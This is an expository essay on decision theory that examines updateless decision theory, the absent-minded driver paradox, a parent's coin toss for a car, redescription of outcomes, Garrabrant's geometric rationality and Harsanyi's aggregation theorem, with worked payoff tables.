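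If the copy that sees 1 chooses A, the result depends on what its program returns when it sees 2, and nothing in the problem connects the two answers. If the copy thinks the other is equally likely to choose either letter, A and B look equally good. It might break the tie alphabetically and choose A. The other copy runs the same program and would do the same, so both would win nothing.

*UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, compares such an agent, which does not team up with its alternate selves, to a player who acts as if their decision were independent of everyone else's.

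Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, compares the four possible maps from numbers to letters:

| Map | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | **$10** |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | **$10** |

Two maps are tied for best, but the tie no longer causes a problem. In McAllister's formal statement, the agent first calculates the best map without using its input, then looks up the map's output for the number it has seen. Both copies do the same calculation, so they break the tie in favour of the same map and choose different letters.

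The difficulty can also arise without a tie. Suppose the copies also receive $4 each if both choose B. A copy that gives the other even odds of choosing A or B values A at $5 and B at $7. If both copies reason this way, they choose B and get $4 each, although either of the good maps would have given them $10 each.

Some readers thought that UDT1 could already solve the original game. Dai's theory gives the agent a "mathematical intuition", a part of the program that estimates what would follow from each output. One reader described an intuition that leads copy 1 to expect that copy 2 will choose B if copy 1 chooses A, and leads copy 2 to expect that copy 1 will choose A if copy 2 chooses B. Each copy then makes the right choice. Another reader called this cheating, because whoever designed the intuition had already picked the winning strategy. That objection seems fair, since the designer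 would have made the choice among whole policies for the agent.

UDT1.1 differs from UDT1 only in which options the agent compares. The agent with squared weights would also pick one of the two winning maps, since either yields $10 for certain.

In the vaccine game, both versions give the same answer. The two rooms are identical, so the copies receive the same input, and choosing an output for that input determines the whole policy.

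### A driver who can't count junctions

Twelve years before Dai's post, economists began to argue about a single person in much the same position as the copies. The example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home. Turning off the highway at the first junction takes him to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), turning off at the second takes him home (a payoff of 4), and passing both means spending the night at a motel (a payoff of 1). The junctions look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

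Piccione and Rubinstein assume that his preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the payoffs are utilities and independence holds from the start.

Without randomising, he can only exit at every junction or continue at every junction. The first junction stops him if he always exits, so the payoffs are 0 and 1, and neither policy ever takes him home. But suppose he rolls a die at each junction and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

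4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

| Policy | Disaster (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss one coin at the bar to pick "always exit" or "always continue" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Toss a new coin at each junction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each junction | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | **4/3** |

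The driver doesn't violate independence by preferring to randomise at each exit rather than always exit or always continue, although, as with button C, he appears to. The axiom applies to lotteries over the two fixed policies, and he gets such a lottery only by randomising once, at the bar. If he selects "always continue" with probability q and "always exit" otherwise, his expected payoff is q, which is never more than 1, the payoff from always continuing. He would violate the axiom if he strictly preferred this single randomisation to both fixed policies, but he has no such preference.

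Randomising at each junction gives him a 2/9 chance of getting home. No lottery over the two fixed policies can get him home, because neither policy ever does. Randomising at each junction therefore produces a different lottery over complete outcomes, and he ranks it by expected utility, as he does the others.

The driver could try to get the same result by doing all his randomising in advance, rolling the die twice at the bar and writing down one instruction for each junction. But to use the list, he would have to know which junction he had reached.

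Piccione and Rubinstein use a result that John Isbell published in 1957 to show that randomising can help only in decision problems they call absent-minded. In these problems, the agent can pass through two situations on the same path without being able to tell them apart. In any other problem, some policy without randomness does at least as well as any policy with it, because the agent faces each decision at most once and could have randomised beforehand. In every absent-minded problem, randomising along the way is strictly better for some choice of payoffs.

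Isbell had in mind an organisation that sends the same instructions to many agents with the same interests. On this reading, the drivers at the two junctions are separate agents following the same instruction, much like the copies in the vaccine game when each tosses its own coin.

### Changing plans on the road

The driver leaves the bar intending to continue with probability 2/3. He was always going to reach a junction, so he learns nothing about the outside world by arriving at one, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein still argue that he may want a new plan.

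To evaluate his options at a junction, he needs a probability α that it is the first. If he made the trip many times under his plan, he would reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first. This makes α equal to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. If he now continues with probability p at this junction and any later one, his expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The part multiplied by α is the value of a trip that is just beginning. The other part is his payoff if he is at the second junction, where continuing gives 1 and exiting gives 4. Setting the derivative to zero gives

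p = (7α − 3)/(6α),

and with α at 3/5 this is 1/3. The new plan looks worth 1.8 at the junction, and the old one only 1.6, so he should exit much more often than he intended.

Continuing with probability 1/3 on every trip would be a bad policy, because the driver would average 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he always drove on to the motel. He maximises expected utility both at the bar and at the junction, yet he is dynamically inconsistent. A predictor made this inconsistency possible in Omega's game, but here it arises without one, because the driver makes the same choice twice within a single branch.

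Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, published in the same journal volume, denied that there was any paradox. They argued that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. He also knows that he follows the same reasoning at both junctions.

Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction and considers continuing with probability q at this one. If this is the first junction, continuing leads to an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, so his choice is worth 2q. If it is the second, his choice is worth 4 − 3q. With probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, the total is

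3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6.

The q cancels, so every choice at this junction is equally good and he has no reason to abandon his plan. He would abandon any other plan, because if he expected to continue with a probability other than 2/3 at the other junction, he would want to use a different probability at this one. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three economists, repeats that what is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal when the driver acts.

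Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this assumption is plausible but not compulsory. They asked why the driver should think that a change of mind at this junction tells him nothing about what he will do at the next, when the circumstances will be identical. They also pointed out that the reply of Aumann and colleagues doesn't help if he has no way to randomise, which may be the case. A driver who plans always to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction. Even if he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed, exiting here looks worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, against 1 for continuing. But a driver who acts on this will exit at the first junction and get 0.

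The economist Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each exits with probability 1/3, which matches the plan made at the bar. There is also an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. It is worth 2 on average, because half the time the agent that continues acts first and the other then takes the exit for home. The driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which agent he is. If the agents had numbers like those in Dai's 2010 game, a policy could use them to assign the two roles.

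Barton Lipman described another approach, in which the driver assumes that whatever he chooses now will also govern any later junction. He then looks for a plan that he would still choose once his beliefs about his location fit that plan. The only such plan is to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could expect at the bar.

Even the agreement that Aumann and colleagues found depends on how one describes the driver's information. They assumed that the junctions fall into separate groups and that the driver can't tell apart any two in the same group. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops that assumption and constructs a case where the plan that was best in advance is no longer optimal when the agent acts.

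The answers differ because they make different assumptions about what the driver's choice controls:

| What the driver takes himself to be choosing | Best chance of continuing |
|---|---|
| What he does at both junctions | 2/3 |
| What he does here and later, believing with probability 3/5 that this is the first junction | 1/3 |
| What he does here only, with 2/3 fixed at the other junction | Any, including 2/3 |

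An updateless driver treats his choice as applying to both junctions. He continues with probability 2/3 even if he never made a plan at the bar, because he can work out at either junction which policy would have been best, and he will reach the same answer at the other. UDT1 is enough for this, since both junctions give him the same input. Aumann and colleagues rely more on the earlier plan, because they hold that the driver's poor memory allows him to coordinate his actions at the two junctions only before he sets out.

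Piccione and Rubinstein report another puzzle about the driver's beliefs on the road, from work by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. At the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At a junction he would refuse that price because the trip now seems worth 1.6, although he always knew that he would reach a junction. The second figure is higher because it averages over visits to junctions instead of trips. Trips that end at home or the motel count twice because they reach two junctions, while trips that end in disaster reach only one.

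The updateless driver uses only the average over trips, so he doesn't need to decide how likely he is to be at the first junction. Dai had noticed the same thing in the vaccine game, where the agent could choose a button without knowing how likely the agent was to be the original.

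## A parent who tosses a coin for the car

The forgetful driver would have violated the independence axiom if he had preferred a single coin toss at the bar to either of his fixed policies. A parent with two children and one car to give away may have such a preference. She thinks it equally good for her son or her daughter to get the car, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either.

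Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised the problem as an objection to the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted moral rankings of social policies to satisfy the expected utility axioms. When two allocations are equally good for society but would benefit different people, Diamond thought it better to hold a fair lottery than to impose either one. In 1989, Machina gave a version in which a mother has a single treat for her children.

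Let S be the outcome in which the son gets the car and D the one in which the daughter does, and suppose for now that these are complete outcomes. The toss is the lottery ½S + ½D. Under independence, a mixture can't be better than both of its parts, so a parent who prefers the toss to both S and D violates the axiom, even if she slightly favours one child.

The parent's coin toss is a real mixture, unlike button C in the vaccine game, which only looked like one, because the coin selects between the same two outcomes she could have chosen outright. Her preference also violates betweenness, the weaker condition that Gul and Lantto connected with planning, because she prefers the toss to either outcome, though she considers the two equally good.

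Suppose the parent scores a lottery by adding the chance that one of the children gets the car to a fifth of the chance of whichever child is less likely to get it. Giving the car to one child outright scores 1, tossing a fair coin scores 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, and giving it to neither child scores 0.

### After the coin has landed

The coin lands in the son's favour, and the daughter asks for another toss. If the parent updates and applies her rule again, handing over the car scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.1, so she tosses again. The same comparison then favours a third toss, whoever won the second, so she never gives the car away.

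Suppose instead that she can toss only once more, for a fee that lowers her score by 0.01. Before the first toss, she would rank her policies like this:

| Policy | Son's chance | Daughter's chance | Score before the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the car to the winner | 1/2 | 1/2 | **1.100** |
| Pay for a second toss only if the son wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.045 |
| Pay for a second toss only if the daughter wins | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.045 |
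| Pay for a second toss either way | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.090 |

A parent who updates pays for a second toss however the first one lands, because she then compares a score of 1.09 for paying to toss again with a score of 1 for giving the car away. She has paid for the even chances that her children already had for free. A sophisticated parent foresees that she will pay for the second toss, but she still makes the first one, because her only alternative is to give the car away outright for a score of 1. This is a money pump in Gustafsson's sense.

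A parent who chooses a policy gives the car to whoever wins the toss. If her daughter loses and complains, she can answer, as Machina would, that the daughter had her chance and that it still counts. What the parent does in one branch of the tree doesn't affect what happens in the other. So if S and D are complete outcomes, her preference for the toss really does violate independence at the level of policies, unlike the game with Omega.

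The parent's starting point matters here too. Suppose the children are twins, and each was equally likely to be born first. A parent who ranks policies from before the birth gives a score of 1.1 to the policy of giving the car to the first-born, and so has no reason to toss a coin. Few parents would think that policy fair to the second-born twin.

### The genie's choice

Benja Fallenstein's argument about a genie that chooses among complete plans, or lookup tables, is meant to show that even someone who chooses a whole policy must satisfy independence. Fallenstein also discusses the parent with the car. The argument has four steps:

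1. The genie chooses once, on a person's behalf, so it needs a ranking of the tables.
2. Outcomes are complete, and they leave out whatever doesn't matter to the person.
3. If two tables give every outcome the same probability, they are equally good.
4. Suppose some event is equally likely under two tables, and both lead to the same lottery if it happens. The genie should then rank the tables by what they lead to if it doesn't happen.

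The fourth step is the independence axiom. The parent can accept the first step, because her scores rank every policy. The third is harder to accept, and Fallenstein admits that it assumes a lot. It implies that if the parent thought the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher equally likely to name either child as the better behaved, she would be just as happy to ask the teacher as to toss the coin. If she disagrees, she cares about something besides the probabilities of S and D, and she should have objected at the third step. But the parent with the scores can agree, because she wants each child to have a chance, and the teacher provides the same chances as the coin.

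To support the fourth step, Fallenstein describes a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega cancels the game, in which case the bet makes no difference. Heads is better if the game goes ahead and no worse if it doesn't, so one should bet on heads. That conclusion is surely right, but it doesn't require independence. Betting on heads gives better odds of more money, so the agent with the squared weights would also bet on heads.

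Fallenstein also compares independence to a rule about evidence. If a person knows that every possible result of an experiment would make her more confident in a hypothesis, she should be more confident already. For a hypothesis H and a result E, this follows from the equation

P(H) = P(E) P(H | E) + P(not E) P(H | not E).

A plan's attractiveness is supposedly meant to work the same way. The parent violates this rule when she compares the toss with giving the car to her daughter. If the coin favours the daughter, both plans give her the car. If it favours the son, the toss leads to S and the gift to D, which the parent finds equally good. The toss is no better than the gift under either result, yet she prefers it beforehand. She can also foresee that the toss's score will fall from 1.1 to 1 however the coin lands.

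The comparison is less helpful than it looks because the equation is a theorem of probability, while the value of a lottery is a weighted sum of this kind only if the evaluation rule is linear in the probabilities. Independence was supposed to establish that linearity. Assigning a score of 1 after the toss means evaluating the son's win as if it had been certain all along, which ignores the chance the daughter had. A parent who follows her policy never uses that score.

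So the fourth step assumes that the value of what happens in one branch can't depend on what would have happened in another. This is separability again, applied to the value of outcomes instead of to choices, and it is the assumption Garrabrant complained about. Fallenstein defends it by saying that a person should want to steer the world towards particular outcomes, and that wanting to steer it towards a probability distribution is a serious mistake.

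*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects can be among its ends, or whether prospects matter only for the outcomes they may lead to. If such attitudes can be ends, the paper argues, an agent's conduct in sequences of choices can't prove it irrational. The parent is a natural example. She tosses the coin to give each child a chance, not as a means to S or D, either of which she could have without it.

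### Is fairness worth any risk?

A milder defence allows the parent to prefer the toss but holds that the axioms don't cover that preference. The LessWrong writer Academian suggested in *VNM expected utility theory* (2010) that the axioms should cover only strong preferences. A preference is strong if the agent would give up some probability of what matters most in the situation to satisfy it. Someone may like green socks better than red ones and still refuse any extra risk of death to get them. On this reading, calling S, D and the toss equally good means only that the parent wouldn't give up any probability of what matters most to get one rather than another.

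How much this requires of her depends on what else is at stake. If someone might die, she only has to refuse to risk a life for a fair toss. If only the car is at stake, she has to refuse any extra risk that neither child gets it. In Academian's example, a lottery gives each child a 49 per cent chance of the car and leaves a 2 per cent chance that neither gets it. The parent must not prefer this lottery to giving one child the car outright. Academian thinks this is reasonable, because she could choose her son with a mental coin toss and favour her daughter on a later occasion.

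The parent with the scores prefers this lottery, since 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 1.078. She would accept up to a 1 in 11 chance of no car, or about 9 per cent. That may be too much risk to take for fairness, but accepting a 2 per cent risk isn't obviously confused. Kendiukhov objects in *On The Independence Axiom* that Academian's defence covers only violations too small to matter. A person who takes bigger risks because she has a large safety net has more than a weak preference.

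Even a faint preference for the toss would violate independence. Academian models faint preferences with a second utility function, which the agent consults only when the first gives a tie. This follows a theory Melvin Hausner published in 1952, which drops continuity but keeps independence. The toss's expected value under the second function is halfway between the values of S and D, so the toss can't rank above both.

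### Putting the toss into the outcome

Academian also suggests describing the outcomes more fully. Let S′ be the son getting the car by winning a toss, and D′ the daughter getting it that way. If S and D have a utility of 1 while S′ and D′ have a utility of 1.1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.1, and the parent satisfies independence. Fallenstein answers the example the same way.

The new description also changes what she should do once the coin has landed. Handing the car to her son now has a utility of 1.1, and another toss can't improve on that. She can update after the first toss and still follow its result, so she no longer needs to choose a policy in advance.

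A technical problem is that the axiom applies to all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives S′ for certain, but a son who is certain to get the car hasn't won it in a fair toss. Academian concedes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes an agent that doesn't care where the probabilities come from. A theory that Bolker published in 1967 avoids the assumption, but it determines the agent's utilities less precisely.

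A larger worry is that the same trick works for almost any agent. If a rule gives each lottery L a value V(L), we can include in every outcome the lottery it came from and give each outcome of L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then V(L), because all its outcomes have that utility. The agent with the squared weights now maximises expected utility too. Different lotteries no longer have any outcomes in common, so they can't share the C that the axiom requires.

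Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after this kind of redescription zero was no longer the same as zero. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription the theory would become empty, both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes them both. But Richard Bradley largely endorses redescription in a 2017 book, according to *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020).

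The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A daughter who lost a fair toss has less to complain about than one whom her mother passed over, so it seems rational to prefer S′ to S. The fact that an outcome came from a particular lottery doesn't seem to justify a preference by itself, so Broome's principle rules out the trick.

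Regret is a harder case. Defenders of the axiom often say that someone with Allais's preferences expects to regret ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. If so, "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing". Baccelli and Mongin reply that this counts only some of the regrets, since someone who took the certain million should also feel regret if the draw reveals that the gamble would have paid five million. Using economists' full theories of regret and disappointment, they find that the redescription can save the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

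A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay proposed removing regret from the choice by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser what the charity received. One reader replied that they would still choose as Allais predicted. This is only one person's answer, but if many people answered the same way, regret could not be the whole explanation.

Broome's principle has critics on both sides. James Dreier objects that a good reason for a preference may not be the agent's own reason. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the second-largest, but takes the smallest when the largest isn't available. Politeness would make sense of both choices. But if the guest wasn't thinking about politeness, redescribing the slices in those terms would excuse what may be a real inconsistency.

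Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the principle too strict. Suppose reason requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Schwarz says she is serving her goals, so the fault lies in what she wants, not how she pursues it. He would put no substantial limits on redescription and accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal, because economists want to predict what consumers do with goods and money, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goal.

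*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* also replies to Broome. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate.

If Schwarz is right, independence gives no grounds for criticizing the parent or anyone else. Satisfying the axiom would not count in an updateless agent's favor, and Kendiukhov would have no reason to praise an agent for violating it.

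### What would have happened to the other child

Suppose the parent secretly intends to toss again if her son wins, but not if her daughter does. The daughter wins the first toss and gets the car. The toss and the gift look just as they would have if the parent had been willing to accept either result, but the son had only a 1/4 chance of getting the car. If the parent wronged him, it was because of what she would have done had he won.

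Recording the tosses provably isn't enough. Suppose the second toss is free and an outcome includes every toss and who gets the car, but nothing about intentions. The parent scores "accept the first result" and "toss again either way" at 1.1 each, and the two policies of tossing again only if a particular child wins the first toss at 1.05 each.

Under expected utility, a policy's value is the average of its value if the son wins the first toss and its value if the daughter does. The two even-handed policies together include accepting and tossing again after each child's win, and so do the two biased ones, so the two pairs have the same total value. But the parent prefers either even-handed policy to either biased one, so no assignment of utilities to these outcomes can match her ranking.

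The outcome could also include her intentions. Fallenstein denies that a child's having had a 50 per cent chance is a property of the world, but accepts that the parent's having assigned that probability is one. This extends easily to an updateless agent, because its policy is a fact about how it works, which a predictor like Omega could discover. If every outcome includes the whole policy, the violation of independence disappears. But two different policies then never share an outcome, so there are no comparisons left to which independence applies.

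Fallenstein even allows preferences about some things that could have happened but didn't. In one example, a manager named Alice gives an employee a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a better project and didn't. Fallenstein says Alice may care whether the company could have given him the project, as long as her preference is about the world and not her own part in it. Otherwise two AIs with the same values could conflict just because each cared about what it could have done itself. The parent can meet this condition if she wants her son to have had a fair chance, whoever tossed the coin.

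Unrealised branches may therefore count as part of an outcome if and only if they give someone a reason to prefer it. In the parent's case they plausibly do, because the children had equal claims to the car and a chance was the most she could give to both. One can then redescribe her violation without allowing every other redescription.

This is harder to do for the agent with the squared weights. When it takes the risky plan and ends up with nothing, it would have to consider that outcome worse because a red card would have paid $1 million, even if it feels no regret and nobody has treated it unfairly. Its only apparent reason is its attitude to the odds, and choosing on that basis violates the independence axiom.

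## Alice, Bob and the geometric average

The parent's way of scoring lotteries suited two children and one car. Scott Garrabrant has proposed a general rule that also allows a lottery to be better than every outcome it might lead to. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title as a name for a group of methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, which for two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product. One of these methods is Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains. John Nash, who devised it, also published an early statement of the independence axiom. Garrabrant rejects the axiom outright in one post of the series.

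### The definition

Garrabrant's agent has several utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution over them that supplies their weights. To score a lottery, the agent first works out its expected utility under each function separately. It then takes the weighted geometric average of the results. With functions U₁ to Uₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the score of a lottery L is

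(expected U₁ of L)^w₁ × (expected U₂ of L)^w₂ × … × (expected Uₙ of L)^wₙ.

An agent that puts all its weight on one function maximises expected utility. The definition therefore covers every agent that satisfies the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, apart from technicalities, and some that don't. Garrabrant says the definition isn't good enough for general use and offers it only for that post.

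The smallest example has two equally weighted utility functions and two outcomes. Outcome X has utility 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, and outcome Y has the reverse. A lottery that gives X with probability q and Y otherwise has expected utilities of q and 1 − q, so its score, their geometric average, is √(q(1 − q)). X and Y each score 0 when certain, but a 50/50 lottery between them scores 0.5.

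An even mix of X with itself is X, which scores 0. An even mix of Y and X is the even toss, which scores 0.5. The agent finds X and Y equally good but prefers the second mix to the first, which violates independence.

Unlike paying Omega, this ranking of lotteries really does violate the independence axiom, because the two mixtures share the same C and no predictor links one side of the toss to the other.

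A reader asked why the definition needs both kinds of average. If the agent used the geometric average for chances too, it would rank lotteries by the expected value of a logarithm, at least when no utility is zero, and this is expected utility with a different utility function. The agent would also satisfy independence if it took the geometric average of the utilities within each outcome and then averaged over the chances. The agent as defined violates the axiom because it calculates the expected utilities first and then takes their geometric average.

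### The couple and the job offer

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston.

But they think Bob has an 80 per cent chance of being offered a job in California. California would be much better for Bob than either city, and about as good for Alice as Boston. They will move there if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the other 80 per cent of cases.

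Garrabrant gives no utilities, but it is easy to find some that fit. Suppose California is worth 0.4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, their weights are equal, and the two cities have the values in the first two rows of this table:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Couple's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.447** |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | **0.608** |
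| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.600 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but when each is mixed with the same 80 per cent chance of California, it prefers the mixture with Atlanta. This is a full reversal, as in Allais's choices.

The geometric average responds to proportional changes. When California is not an option, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's expected utility by 50 per cent but cuts Bob's by 60 per cent. When California is likely, the same change raises hers by 10 per cent and cuts his by less than 7 per cent. With these utilities, the plan with Atlanta scores higher than the one with Boston whenever the chance of an offer is above one half.

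If the couple instead took the ordinary average of the two expected utilities, Boston would stay ahead, by 0.05 on its own and by 0.01 in the mixture, as independence requires.

One reader thought it more natural for the couple to compensate whoever has worse luck. If the offer doesn't come, Bob has lost the job he wanted, and under the plan he also ends up in the city he likes least. A couple that cared about fairness in each outcome, rather than in what each person could expect beforehand, might take the geometric average within each outcome. They would then choose Boston whenever there was no offer, and would not violate the axiom.

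### When the offer doesn't come

Suppose the couple has planned on Atlanta, no offer comes, and a trader lets them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple that updates and reapplies its rule compares Boston's 0.447 with Atlanta's 0.346 and pays, although it could have planned on Boston for free. It would pay much more than a penny, because Boston would still score higher than Atlanta even if the switch lowered Alice's and Bob's utilities by almost 0.1 each.

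Garrabrant answers that the couple doesn't want to switch, so the trader makes no money. They still count the possible worlds in which Bob went to California, and because he does so well in those worlds, he can accept Atlanta in this one. This is the resolute choice that McClennen defended, with fairness as the motive.

Garrabrant then supposes that the couple had a job offer, decided on California, and never thought about the other cities. Overnight the money for the job disappears. He suggests that they might ask what they would have chosen if they had considered this possibility in advance, and move to Atlanta. But this time Bob never agreed to anything. DiGiovanni's doubt about paying Omega applies here too, because Bob is supposed to honour a commitment that no earlier decision-maker wanted.

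The answer also depends on the date from which the couple judges the policies. Suppose that a year earlier California was only a one-in-ten prospect. The best policy as judged from then is to choose Boston whenever there is no offer, even if Bob came close to getting one. As judged from the week before the decision, it is Atlanta. The earlier date favors Bob and the later one favors Alice, so a couple that wants to be fair also needs a fair way to choose the date.

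### Does updatelessness permit violations or require them?

Garrabrant made his remark that expected utility maximisation is a mistake in a December 2022 answer to *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a post that questioned the place of such agents in arguments about AI risk. He objected to a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an agent sees how a coin has landed, updates, and then treats its remaining gamble, a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, as the only thing that matters. Garrabrant replied that agents that are stable under reflection don't do this, although every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that they do. He meant this as a criticism of the theory itself, a stronger claim than that humans lack utility functions.

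He is mostly right about what the arguments assume. Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out a well-known argument that combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with the claim that violating an axiom leads to a guaranteed loss. The theorem involves no observations, but the claim that violating independence leads to a guaranteed loss relies on separability. So do Hammond's and Wakker's proofs, and even Fallenstein's argument about a genie that never observes anything.

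Such arguments may not all imply that the agent stops caring about worlds it has ruled out. An agent that maximises expected utility over whole policies still pays Omega after tails, for the sake of a prize it could have won on heads. So one could accept an argument for expected utility over policies without discarding those worlds.

Garrabrant's claim could be taken to show either that updatelessness permits an agent to violate independence or that it requires a violation. When a reader asked why UDT should use expected utility at all, he answered that it doesn't have to. It could take any complete and transitive ordering of lotteries as its input, and the agent would carry out the policy whose lottery ranked highest. The geometric average, expected utility and the squared weights each supply such an ordering. Garrabrant added that he was denying only that rational agents must have a utility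 function, not that they can.

Elsewhere he sounds as if he accepts the stronger conclusion. He has said that reflective stability led him to reject utility, and that a mind following the usual reasoning for independence apparently can't be stable. When he gives up updating, he wrote, "the independence axiom, and thus utility goes along with it". But giving up updating removes a reason to accept the axiom without giving a reason to violate it. To show that updateless agents must violate independence, he would have to show that maximising expected utility over policies is unstable or irrational. He doesn't try to, and his own definition counts an agent that maximises this way as geometrically rational. In the same discussion he describes his aim as replacing utility functions with something more general, rather than something incompatible with them.

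So his arguments support permission. There is a requirement in the other direction, because Wakker's proof shows that Alice and Bob must give up separability to keep to their compromise.

Vladimir Nesov questioned whether the axiom has anything to apply to. He argued that coherence is a relation between decisions, and an agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence makes only one decision. To test whether the agent satisfies independence, we would have to ask what it would choose if most of its policies became unavailable, which never happens. Garrabrant agreed that this makes it odd to state UDT in terms of expected utility.

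The same exchange also contains an objection to Garrabrant. If an updateless agent has nothing to be coherent with, then updatelessness lacks an account of coherence and gives no grounds for calling expected utility a mistake. This objection seems fair, because a version of UDT that accepts any ordering would accept one that ranks less money above more, even for an agent that wants money. Some other standard has to exclude such orderings, and Garrabrant's argument doesn't show that this standard can't include independence.

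### A utility function that depends on the offer

Another reader tried to reproduce the couple's plan with a single utility function. If the offer comes, the couple values places as Bob does, with 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California. If it doesn't come, the couple values them as Alice does, with 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for Boston. (The reader assigned the 0.3 to California, evidently by mistake.) The plan with Atlanta then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, against 0.80 for the plan with Boston. The couple still prefers Atlanta after learning that there is no offer, so Alice and Bob can update without abandoning their plan.

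This function reproduces the couple's choice in the example but not how they rank other lotteries. It would also have them choose Atlanta if Bob's chance of an offer had been one in a hundred, or if there had never been a job. Garrabrant's couple would choose Boston if there had never been a job and, with the utilities in the table, also at one in a hundred. To match these choices, the utility of living in Atlanta would have to depend on how likely California had been. That makes the lottery part of the outcome, which can reconcile almost any rule with the independence axiom, as the parent's case showed.

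The reader's more fundamental objection was that agents should care about events in the world rather than their own probabilities. Fallenstein raises the same objection to the example of the parent with the car.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Garrabrant's critics appeal to Harsanyi, the target of Diamond's coin toss objection. In the 1950s Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if every member satisfies the expected utility axioms, the group's own ranking satisfies them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

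One critic concluded that only a weighted sum should be called a group's preferences. Groups may have good reasons to use another rule, such as making it harder for members to gain by lying about what they want. But on this view the geometric average is a decision procedure, and calling it a form of rationality misleads people into thinking it competes with expected utility.

Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Garrabrant denies. But it does clarify what the axiom commits a group to. Suppose Alice and Bob each want a hat that they can't share, and each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise. Under a weighted sum, Alice gets the hat for certain if her weight is even slightly larger than Bob's. If the weights are exactly equal, every way of allocating the hat is equally good, and the smallest bribe could decide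 who gets it. Under the geometric average, the best lottery gives each a chance equal to their weight, so a weight of 0.6 gives Alice a 60 per cent chance.

Wei Dai had described a similar case with two AIs, one of which wants paperclips and the other staples. Each is satisfied only if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its favourite product. They could fight or merge into a single AI. If the merged AI maximises an equally weighted sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the worse odds would then refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two agents that are rational by the usual standard might agree to merge only into an agent that is not rational by that standard.

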